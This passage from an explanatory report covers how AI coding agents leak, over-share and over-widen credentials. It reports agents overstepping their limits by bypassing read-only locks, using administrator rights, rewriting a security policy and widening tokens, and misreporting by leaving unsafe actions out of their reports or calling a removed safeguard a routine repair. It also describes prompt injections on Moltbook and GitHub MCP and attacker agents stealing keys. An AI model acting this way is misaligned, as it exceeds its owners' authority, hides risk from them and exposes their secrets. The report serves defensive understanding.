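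News reports often give a larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, which comes from a wider search that also covered older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. Menow's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* rightly warns against adding the two totals together, since the searches had different scopes. The larger total also includes some secrets that remained only in Git's history because someone had deleted the files containing them.

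For the narrower search, Apiiro also reported that Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories, or 49%. The 1,105 are most likely the repositories that held the 1,122 current files with secrets, since a repository can contain more than one copy. Dividing 539 by 1,994 would give a misleading 27%, because the co-authorship figure does not cover the wider search.

Apiiro judged the secrets by format and context without trying them, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key had worked. Standard scanners performed poorly on the same files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 escaped both. That means only 300 were caught by both tools. Scanners mostly look for a known prefix or a long random string, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which may be an ordinary word.

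A few days later, GitGuardian published a much larger count, which Infobae reports covered everything users pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including what they had since removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of those credentials worked when it detected them. Apiiro's snapshot of current files therefore probably missed most of the secrets that had been public at some point. Monthly leaks fell by 92%, from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian said it did not know why.

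The same permission file also turns up in published software packages. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that a developer who publishes a project folder to the npm registry may include the file without noticing. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages, found the file in 428, and found credentials in 33 of those files. That rate, about one in 13, is far higher than on GitHub, but 33 files are too few to say much about the difference.

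Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded that Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so users must have created the exposed copies by hand and committed them. He also said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. GitGuardian disputes his explanation. It checked about 3,000 appearances of secrets in these files, and every one was in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes.

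GitGuardian has good evidence of who wrote the rules, but its evidence doesn't show who committed the files. In about half of the repositories, co-author labels show that Claude took part in a commit that changed the file. However, that commit may have changed a different line from the one with the secret, and users can switch the labels off. Most likely, the program stored the secret, and then either the agent or the user committed the file without looking at it.

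Apiiro reproduced the problem with two of Anthropic's current models and attributed it to Claude Code, not to the model. Claude Code is responsible for saving the rule, but the rule's contents also depend on how the agent writes the command. If the agent writes `$DB_PASSWORD` instead of the password itself, the saved rule contains only the variable's name. Apiiro recommends this, and also suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern that doesn't include the password keeps it out of the file, but also lets the agent run every other matching command without asking.

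## Secrets sent to model providers and other outside services

An agent can also expose a secret without leaving it in a file. When the agent calls an outside service, it sends text to another company, which can immediately read any secret the text contains.

Sending the shop's payment key to the payment service is use, because that service issued the key and already has a record of it. Sending the key to any other company exposes it, unless the owner permits that company to read it. The two kinds of request can look almost identical:

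```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY" "$PAYMENT_URL"
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY" "$ECHO_URL"
```

The `curl` program sends web requests, and both commands put the key in a header. The first sends it to the payment service. The second sends it to an echo service, which replies with a copy of whatever it receives. An agent might run the second command to check whether it has formatted the header correctly, but doing so gives the key to the echo service's operator, and also to the model, because the reply enters its context. The shell fills in the key's value, so an agent can send the key to the wrong host, for example by mistyping the address, even if the key was never in its context.

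### Searches, error reports and public posts

Other leaks start with a secret already in the agent's context. Suppose a badly written library reports a failed payment as "Invalid API key: sk_live_EXAMPLE". The agent sends the whole message to a search service to find out what it means, and the search company receives the key. Searching for only "Invalid API key" would have returned the same results.

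The agent might instead report the fault to the library's maintainers and attach the failed request, including its headers. If the bug tracker is public, anyone can then read the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend stripping such records of authorization headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses, and signed URLs, which are links that open a private file for anyone who has them. They also recommend a list of permitted destinations. Such a list would block the echo service and the mistyped address, but not a report to a bug tracker that the agent has good reason to use.

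Some agents post in public as part of their normal activity. Moltbook, a discussion site launched in late January 2026, lets people post only through their AI agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of its posts and comments for text that looked sensitive and found 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

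Zhang and colleagues found these strings by pattern matching and do not report checking whether any of them were live keys. Some may be placeholders or invented examples, especially since nearly 14% of the site's posts touched on security and attacks. The count may also include the same string many times, because about half of the comments were exact copies of a template. But the search would have missed any password without a recognisable format.

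Even at face value, the numbers are small. The 101 agents made up 0.4% of the 27,269 on the site, and the 572 matches were about 1.2 per 1,000 posts and comments. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the 25,376 matches of all kinds, which led Zhang and colleagues to suspect that a few operators use automated tools to extract credentials from other agents. But that agent's matches were for environment variables, IP addresses and internal web addresses, so they are weak evidence of who posted the API keys or why.

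One Moltbook post shows how someone could collect API keys there. Its hidden instructions told any agent that read it to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and the agent's username, which would reveal which agents obey text they come across. Someone could use the same trick to request an API key, and the reply would be public. Deleting the reply might not help, because the public archive that Zhang and colleagues used takes daily snapshots of the site.

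### Is the model's provider an outsider?

If the payment key is in the context of a model that runs on a provider's servers, the provider has it before the agent calls any other service. This exposes the key unless the provider belongs to P, the group that the owner permits to read it.

One view is that the model provider belongs among the parties trusted with the key. The owner chose the provider and knew that the agent could not work without sending it text. The contract limits how the provider may use that text and how long it may keep it. Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial users of Claude Code, for example, is 30 days. The owner probably already trusts other companies with the key, such as the company that runs the build system and stores its environment variables. If the provider were an outsider, an owner who pasted a key into the chat and asked the agent to use it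 would have exposed the key just by making the request.

The opposite view is that the owner agreed to send prompts but did not agree to send keys. Permission to read a prompt need not include permission to read a key inside it, as with a repository. Kenney and colleagues call pasting a key into a chat a boundary violation. Kevin Roleke, who compared coding agents for a personal blog, worries that a rogue employee or a break-in could expose the text even if the provider never trains a model on it.

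Companies have lost control of text that users gave to their AI systems. Truffle Security searched AI training data for secrets and found a working key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, tied to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and other people had copied it about 18 times.

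In 2025, Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* described an open server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes several popular AI apps. Anyone who found the server could read users' prompts and login tokens as they arrived. It held only two to seven days of logs, but specialised search engines had been able to see it for about nine weeks when the researchers discovered it. A short retention period limits what a thief can take in a single visit but gives little protection against continuous monitoring. Someone who watched this server throughout could have collected about nine weeks of prompts.

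The owner decides who belongs to P, so neither view fits every case. An owner who pastes a key into the chat, knowing that the model runs elsewhere, has let the provider read it. In the NordLayer case, the assistant needed one GitLab token but sent the AI service the whole file, including production passwords. Unless the company had agreed to share those passwords, the assistant exposed them. Penligent, a security vendor, similarly distinguishes a coding agent that sends the one file a question requires from one that uploads the whole repository, and an owner's consent to the first does not cover the second.

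If the provider does belong to P, sending it a key exposes nothing, but a later break-in does. In June 2024, as Kenney and colleagues recount, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for the applications it hosted, and advised them to replace their credentials. Those customers had given Hugging Face the secrets on purpose. The exposure began when an intruder could read them. (Kenney and colleagues caution that the announcement doesn't establish that the intruder took every secret.)

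An owner can measure what an agent sends. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six open-source projects, gave coding agents tasks in them, and placed a proxy between each agent and the provider. The proxy recorded every outgoing message, so searching the records would show which secrets had left the machine.

### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore and a team at the security company Dragos studied what happens to a prompt after that. Between July and November 2026, they sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing secret links and canary credentials, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Canary credentials are fake credentials, and any attempt to use one reveals that someone has read it.

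UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an account from Ars Technica, reports that each secret went into only one request to one provider, so if someone used a secret, Moore could look up which request had contained it. The business site Under30CEO, in *AI Data Privacy Gap*, adds that each prompt contained a one-time link, a fake login and a real AWS key to an empty account.

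The most serious finding was that outsiders had obtained data from at least three hosting providers, companies that run models on their own servers for other people. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours, and made tens of thousands of calls with them. UA.News reports that the thieves checked whether the keys opened stored files or further secrets, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own users to keep their access.

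Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the thieves were copying data at the point where requests entered the provider's systems. Many providers offer a setting called zero data retention, under which they promise not to store prompts in long-term databases or caches, but this can't protect a prompt that someone copies on arrival.

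A used canary key is strong evidence that someone outside had read the prompt. Dragos itself could have leaked the keys, but then the thieves should have had keys from prompts sent to many providers rather than a few. The count of stolen keys is a minimum, since a thief who copies a key and never tries it leaves no trace. A couple of hundred keys in nearly two million prompts is about one in 10,000. That rate is not the risk for an ordinary prompt, because it depends on how many prompts Moore's team sent to each provider, and the thefts were concentrated at a few.

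Moore also found leaks that required no break-in. In an inference marketplace, resellers compete to run a model for the customer. Several of them could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. To trace the leaks, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets. Under30CEO reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes and that hundreds included a system the team could not identify.

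### Links that MiniMax opened

The third finding was that privacy settings did not stop a Chinese AI company's systems from opening the secret links from prompts. Between July and October, the systems opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to the company's models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The higher figure may only reflect the routes that those prompts took.

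ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts* reports that Moore identified the company to Reuters as MiniMax. Someone or something using an internet connection in Singapore opened the links repeatedly, two or three days after Dragos sent them. The links were opened only when a provider forwarded the prompt to MiniMax's own cloud, and not when another company ran MiniMax's models itself, so the risk came from where the model ran.

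MiniMax responded that its security system had collected links from messages that other providers forwarded, and had opened some automatically to check for threats. It said it had kept no complete conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. The automatic checks could explain many of the visits, because software can open a link without any person reading the prompt. They don't explain why one link turned up weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it, and MiniMax's statement doesn't address that link.

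A company that keeps only the links is still storing secrets if any of those links are private, because a private link works for anyone who has it, much like a bearer token.

### How the hosting companies lost the prompts

OpenRouter gives developers one address and one key for hundreds of models and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. After the experiment, OpenRouter removed three hosting providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. It said nobody had broken into its own systems.

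Accounts differ on which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, although those three companies have published their own disclosures.

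The three disclosures describe different failures. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July, which may have contained many more credentials. The outsider could download these samples only because Together AI had stored them.

Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that processed requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Deleting prompts quickly would have helped less in this case, because an attacker on such a server may be able to read each prompt as it arrives. Novita said a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November. A customer who had deliberately chosen Novita could not have prevented this.

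Novita's account describes a mistake, not a break-in, so the three providers in these disclosures may not be the three that Dragos found compromised.

### Routers and direct providers

Each company that handles a prompt can normally read all of it, and each has its own rules. *Is OpenRouter safe?* (2026), a guide from the AI company nexos.ai, says that OpenRouter doesn't store prompts by default, but that the provider it forwards them to may have different retention terms. Moore says the privacy settings failed because such a setting "only binds the first hop". The argument that the owner chose the provider is weak if the owner has no contract with the second or third company. An owner who accepts a router's default pool of providers may not even know the providers' names.

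Some routers take credentials themselves. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, in which 17 (about 4%) accessed AWS keys belonging to the researchers. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious tool calls into the model's replies, which an agent might carry out. Xcitium also reports that poorly secured relay services collected 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions, many of them unattended. Xcitium sells security products and gives only a summary, but the number of credentials collected suggests that agents often put credentials in what they send.

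Moore advises owners to run models on their own machines if they can afford to, and otherwise to deal directly with a large, established provider. Dealing directly avoids resellers, so settings don't get lost between companies and the owner has only one contract to read.

However, the experiment doesn't show how often first-tier providers leak. ENTER.CO reports that Dragos sent all of its prompts through OpenRouter. If so, it tested no direct connections. Other accounts say only that the prompts went to AI providers. A direct connection also doesn't protect secrets if the company receiving them handles prompts badly. MiniMax develops its own models, and the visits to secret links came after prompts reached its own cloud.

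Two of the lessons apply to a first-tier provider. It receives the prompt in readable form, and an intruder in the right part of its systems could copy prompts whatever the retention period. There is less evidence that this has happened. In November 2025, an attacker took data about some of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. OpenAI said the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the attacker got no prompts, passwords or API keys, and that customers did not need to replace their keys. The incident shows that a large provider's suppliers are also a risk, although Mixpanel held much less than a router does.

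Self-hosting a router keeps prompts away from resellers, but the owner then has to secure it. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon uncovered in October and November 2026. The attackers' agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM, a program that companies use as their own router. The agents extracted the API keys, checked that the keys worked, and used them to pay for the model that ran the next search. Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into every target in their records.

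With any provider, a filter can remove keys in known formats from prompts before they leave the machine. It can still miss passwords, for the same reason that scanners missed them in Claude Code's settings files.

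## Widening what a token is allowed to do

An agent can make a credential more dangerous without letting anyone new read it. If the shop's agent gives its own token more permissions than the job needs, the agent can do more with the token, and so can anyone who gets hold of it later.

Widening often starts with a refusal. The service rejects a request that the token's scope doesn't cover, and the agent looks for a change that will get rid of the error. It has several options:

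- rewrite the policy that governs the token so that it allows everything
- ask for full access to a repository when it only needs to read the files
- remove the expiry date from a token that keeps running out in the middle of a task
- create a second, long-lived token and leave the first one in place.

The broadest change is often the quickest. To make a narrow fix, the agent has to work out which action the service refused and on which resource, and the next command may fail because it needs a different permission. A wildcard, a symbol that stands for every possible value, ends all such errors at once. The task then succeeds, so nothing prompts the owner to look at the permissions again.

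An agent can make these changes itself only if its credential lets it edit permissions or create tokens. Otherwise it has to ask the owner or use another credential it finds. Using a found credential is misuse, but it doesn't widen what any token is allowed to do.

People leave surplus permissions in place too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. These permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them.

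### One cloud policy before and after

Suppose the shop keeps its product pictures with the cloud provider AWS, in a storage area called `shop-pictures`. A policy lists what AWS will let the agent's credential do. At first it allows the agent to read the pictures:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-pictures/*"
```

The owner asks the agent to add a picture, and AWS refuses the upload. Adding one action, `s3:PutObject`, for the same storage area would be enough. The agent writes this instead:

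```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*"
```

The first asterisk stands for every action in every AWS service, and the second for every resource in the account. Unless another policy blocks something, the credential now has roughly an administrator's powers.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) sorts AWS permissions by what an attacker could do with them. Its categories show how much the shop's agent has added:

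| New capability | Example in the shop's account |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | List the account's users and the names of its stored secrets |
| Credential access | Read the payment key or database password, if the owner stores them with AWS |
| Privilege escalation | Take on the role of another system, or change the code it runs |
| Data theft, tampering and destruction | Copy, alter or delete customer orders and backups |
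| Resource hijacking | Run programs at the owner's expense |
| Denial of service | Shut down the server behind the checkout |
| Defence evasion | Stop the activity log or delete its records |

Credential access matters most here because the agent's credential can now fetch others. A thief who copies it may also gain access to whatever those credentials unlock, including accounts outside AWS.

The credential itself hasn't changed, so someone who copied it last month, when it could only read product pictures, also gets the wider access.

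### How widening and leaking multiply

The same parties can read the secret before and after the change, so widening is not exposure. Its effect shows up in a simple product:

expected loss = chance of misuse × value within reach

In a hypothetical case, the narrow policy gives access to $2,000 and the wide one to $200,000. The chance that the credential is misused during its lifetime is 0.1% if it stays secret and 5% if it leaks.

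| | Not leaked (0.1%) | Leaked (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow policy ($2,000)** | $2 | $100 |
| **Wide policy ($200,000)** | $200 | $10,000 |

Widening alone adds $198 to the expected loss and leaking alone adds $98, but doing both, in either order, adds $9,998. Most of the danger therefore comes from the combination. An agent that widens an already leaked token raises the owner's expected loss about as much as one that leaks an already widened token.

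Removing a token's expiry date raises the other factor, the chance of misuse. If that chance is 0.5% each month (also an invented figure), it totals 0.5% for a token that lasts one month and 1 − 0.995^36, or about 16.5%, for one that lasts three years. Creating a second token adds another secret that could leak, and revoking the first doesn't disable the second.

The product is only a rough guide. A thief rarely takes everything within reach, so the full value overstates the likely loss. But widening a token's permissions can also raise the chance of misuse, because a key to a whole account is more attractive than a key to some pictures. The agent's own mistakes can also cause losses. Under the narrow policy, a badly written clean-up command could not have deleted the shop's backups.

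### How agents respond to a refusal

The closest measurements concern files and tools rather than tokens. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, with one language model simulating the user and the computer and another acting as the agent. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got an error saying the file was read-only. The three models tested unlocked the file or bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of runs.

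An agent might reasonably mistake a read-only file for a fault to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. This suggests that stating limits can help, although simulated file locks may not predict how an agent treats a cloud policy.

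Agents seem more likely to use power they already have than to change the rules. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and simulated ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. The agents showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 64.9% of 2,000 runs, and left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports.

Two of the scenarios involved a file the agent lacked permission to read. In 144 runs of these scenarios with GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases in which the agent used administrator rights or tried to, but only 13 in which it changed access permissions or tried to. Ten of the 13 came from a single agent system, Magentic-One. Excess permissions an owner has already granted may therefore be a bigger problem than agents changing permissions.

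After a tool fails, an agent may seek wider access even when wider access would not help. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Any one of these tools could do the job, but the low-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Six models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks, while three did so in less than 10%.

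GPT-5.2, one of the three, went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one in 13 more tasks after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 more after trying two. The most common problem for both GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet was what Yang and colleagues call temporal persistence, at rates of 16.5% and 6.6% in those tasks. An owner could easily miss this kind of widening, since a token with no end date looks the same as one that expires while the task is running.

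No case from 2026 clearly documents an agent widening its own grant in real use. The closest is a story George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told at a conference in March. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), a company gave an agent its security policy, and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the restrictions. The account doesn't name the company or describe what changed, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such agents.

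Other reports describe slightly different behavior. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala recalls a test assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent dashboard owner, the assistant tried to grant the access directly, though to a person rather than to itself. Lim and Neo also cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job. The copying did not change what the tokens permitted.

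### A broad token and a new one

In the 2025 GitHub case, security researchers demonstrated that planted text could lead an agent to publish private files. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the test, which used demonstration repositories. The researchers asked the agent only to look at the open issues in a public repository, and it published details including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

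heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack needed no bug in the server, because the agent worked through the user's own account. Nobody widened the token during the attack. It was already too broad, which Ganesan identifies as the root cause.

A token limited to the public repository would have left the chance of misuse the same but put no private files within reach. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and also proposes a rule that it may use only one repository per session. Under that rule, the owner could keep a token for several repositories and still stop the agent from carrying private text into a public one. (Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules.)

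NordLayer's second incident, which TechRadar also reports, involved a new token. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant said it would.

The original connection was as narrow as before, but the assistant now had a way around it. The employee may well have had permission to read the pages personally, since the block applied to the assistant's connection. But the company had set the restriction, so the employee had no authority to lift it. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika argues that agents don't know a company's rules unless someone tells them. The assistant should at least have asked whether the block was deliberate before helping to get past it.

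### Damage, overstepping or risk

Widening a token's permissions leaves a fault in the account's settings but doesn't expose the secret, as a leak does. Outsiders still can't pass as the token's holder, so the owner doesn't need a new secret. The owner does lose some time restoring the old policy and checking what happened in between, but this loss is usually small.

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar distinction, listing leaked credentials separately from "infrastructure exposure", which includes AI-written AWS policies that allow too much. It defines harm to an agent's owner as a fall in the owner's utility, a measure of how well things are going for the owner. Whether an unused wildcard permission counts as harm then depends on whether risk alone lowers that utility, which is again the dispute over whether risk is a harm.

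The agent did wrong by overstepping its authority, even if the change caused no harm. *SkillScope* (2026) treats an action as over-privileged if it goes beyond the authority in the user's prompt or isn't necessary for the task. By this test, permission to upload pictures is acceptable if the owner asked for an upload but excessive if the owner asked only for a list of pictures. The wildcard permission is excessive in both cases.

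This classification indicates little about how serious the change is. An agent oversteps whether it adds one unnecessary read permission or makes itself an administrator. The classification also depends on what the owner said, and many owners say nothing about permissions until something goes wrong. If the owner says to "fix the permissions however you like", it is hard to say that granting wildcard permissions exceeds the instruction, although it puts the account in just as much danger.

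Imposed risk best describes the change itself. It applies whether or not the owner agreed, and the product gives a way to measure it. It also explains why widening is easier to repair than exposure. The owner can't make an outsider forget a secret but can restore the previous policy in a minute, which removes the danger if nobody has used the extra permissions.

The owner needs to check that condition, because while the wildcard was in force, its holder could have created another user or token that would keep working after the owner narrowed the original. The owner should therefore look for new credentials as well as unusual activity. A gap in the activity log is especially suspicious, because the wildcard also lets its holder switch the log off.

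### Approval without understanding

Suppose the agent asks, "May I update the policy so the upload works?" and the owner says yes without knowing what the asterisks mean. The expected loss is the same as if the agent had changed the policy without asking. But whether the agent overstepped now depends on how it described the change. If it said the policy would give it control of the whole account, the owner made a poor decision. If it mentioned only the upload, the agent went beyond what the owner agreed to.

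In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to unlock a file and correctly identified the setting responsible. It said it would clear the setting, finished the task, and never relocked the file or raised the matter with the user. Lim and Neo point out that it presented each step as a routine repair, so a user reading the log would not see that it had removed a safeguard. Approving steps based on such descriptions would therefore give the user little protection.

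A person can also make the change on an agent's advice. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes how, in March 2026, an agent posted a technical answer on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. Meta is right that a person changed the access, but the employee did not understand the effect of the change and made it partly because of the agent's advice.

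Ganesan's proposed design would make approvals more specific. The owner would see a plain-language version of a mandate before signing it. An agent that passed work to another agent could give it only the same permissions or fewer.

Even without such a system, the shop's agent could ask for permission to "add files to the picture folder until Friday". An owner who has never read a cloud policy can understand that request and tell that it doesn't include the customer orders.

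## What replacing a leaked credential repairs, and at what cost

The payment service can issue the shop a new key in a moment. The owner then has to install it in every program that used the old key and work out whether anyone else used the old key in the meantime.

### Rotation step by step

1. The owner lists every system that uses the old key. For the shop, this might be the checkout, a script that sends monthly totals to the accountant, and a stock program that someone set up two years ago and forgot. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets*, a guide from the company behind the secrets manager Vault, suggests checking the company's inventory of systems and the access rules of the secrets manager. The payment service's request log helps too, though a month of records won't reveal a script that runs once a year.
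2. The owner issues a new key and, unless the danger is urgent, leaves the old one working. This is a good moment to drop any permissions the job doesn't need.
3. The owner moves each system to the new key. If the programs fetch the key from a secrets manager, one change there reaches all of them, apart from programs that keep their own copy until they restart.
4. The owner revokes the old key and tests that the service refuses it.
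5. The owner checks the logs for everything that happened between the leak and the revocation. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, recommends looking for new keys, new accounts and new role assignments, because intruders commonly use these to stay in.

It's easy to mistake the third step for the fourth. HashiCorp's sample commands generate a new password and save it in Vault, which updates the programs that read it from there. But the database checks passwords against its own record, and until someone changes that record too, it accepts only the old password.

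HashiCorp also tells owners to remove the old secret from Git history, backups, logs and documentation, and warns that attackers could otherwise get back in. For the shop's key, this cleanup adds little protection, because a revoked key no longer works. The warning applies more when someone has reused a password elsewhere, or when a system the owner missed in the first step still accepts the old secret.

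### An outage caused by rotation

Replacing a credential can disrupt a service even when nothing has leaked. Cloudflare's file storage service, R2, uses a set of credentials to reach the machines that hold its data, and engineers regularly replace those credentials as a precaution. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones describes a replacement that stopped all uploads to R2 and about 35% of downloads for 67 minutes.

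The engineers created new credentials at 19:49 and correctly kept the old ones working. At 20:19 they sent the new credentials to R2, but omitted an option from two commands, so the credentials went to a development copy of the service. At 20:37 they deleted the old credentials, which the live service was still using.

Nothing seemed wrong for an hour, because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. When errors appeared at 21:38, the engineers suspected that the new credentials had failed to spread. They created another set and sent it to the same wrong copy at 22:30. Six minutes later they found the mistake in the live service's release history, and R2 recovered nine minutes after that with no data lost.

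Cloudflare's procedure had put monitoring after deletion. Its engineers must now confirm in the storage logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. For this check, the logs record the last few characters of the credential's identifier, which does not reveal the secret. The shop's owner can similarly wait for the checkout's first successful request with the new key before deleting the old one. An agent rotating the credential needs the same check because it could leave out the same option.

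If the old credentials had leaked, the slow deletion would also have let a thief keep using them for up to an hour after the engineers thought they had shut them off.

### What leaks and repairs have cost

The Cloudflare outage was short compared with one at Microsoft. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022), which collects advice from practitioners, cites a 14-hour outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2021 after an error in rotating an authentication secret.

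Figures for the labour are harder to find. GitHub lists investigation, rotation and auditing among the costs of a leak, along with legal fees and higher insurance premiums, but says only that the work takes significant engineering time. The work varies greatly with how much the owner has to replace. After an intruder got into the customer records it kept at Salesforce in August 2025, Cloudflare disconnected every outside program linked to those records and issued new secrets for each program. It then replaced the secrets for all its accounts with outside internet services, in case the stolen data helped the intruder get into them.

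Losses from misuse are better documented. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* describes a leaked AWS storage key that also had permission to start virtual machines. An attacker started 140 of them, and by morning the owner had a $6,000 bill. Attackers who use stolen credentials to run AI models have caused much larger bills. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's security company Mandiant dealt with several such cases in 2026. Some victims' fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Companies call Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to the average leak.

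### How long leaked secrets keep working

Most owners do not replace leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. The share was 66% for secrets leaked in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

If leaks from different years follow a similar course, nearly a quarter of secrets stop working fairly soon and very few stop working later. A secret that is still valid a year after it leaked will probably be valid the year after that. Even the 36% of secrets from 2022 that no longer worked may overstate how many owners took action. GitGuardian's chart labels all of these "rotated", but some may have expired or belonged to accounts that closed. The retest also leaves out passwords and other secrets that GitGuardian cannot check.

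GitGuardian's explanation is that teams fear an outage. The Cloudflare incident makes that fear reasonable. But some owners probably don't know about the leak. GitGuardian has sent nearly 12 million warning emails to about 6 million developers, although it's unclear how many read the warnings.

Developers don't always replace a secret even when they know it has leaked. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) interviewed developers who had all experienced a leak. Ten had revoked or changed the secrets once they found out, and only five had acted immediately. Three had neither revoked nor changed them. Most thought their process had worked well in general, but five called it cumbersome, and one regretted being unable to say "with 100% certainty" that nobody had ever misused the secrets.

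Credentials leaked on public websites also stay exposed for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced verified credentials through nine snapshots of the web and found that they remained there for 12 months on average and up to 60. Only 10% disappeared in the first month. The standard deviation was 14 months, more than the average, so a minority that lasted for years must have pulled the average up.

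Delay in replacing a leaked credential can let the thief use it again. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attack in mid-May 2026 in which someone used stolen Microsoft secrets to publish malicious software packages. Security researchers believe that Microsoft removed the packages but never replaced the secrets, and that the same attacker later used those secrets to compromise 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

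### How quickly thieves act

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI framework built for security testing, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. Their agents then used the stolen logins inside the companies that owned the applications. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that in one case, an agent took five minutes from starting its search to stealing data from Azure Key Vault, a service in which companies store other secrets.

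Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was a single case, not an average. It also measures the time from the start of the search, not from the leak. The secret could have been on GitHub for a day or three years before the agent looked.

An experiment with canary credentials timed a later stage, from theft to first use. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr describes decoy servers that gave fake AWS credentials to anyone who asked for certain files. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and tried to run an AI model with them within ten seconds. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, also within ten seconds. AWS refused every attempt because the credentials had no permission to run anything.

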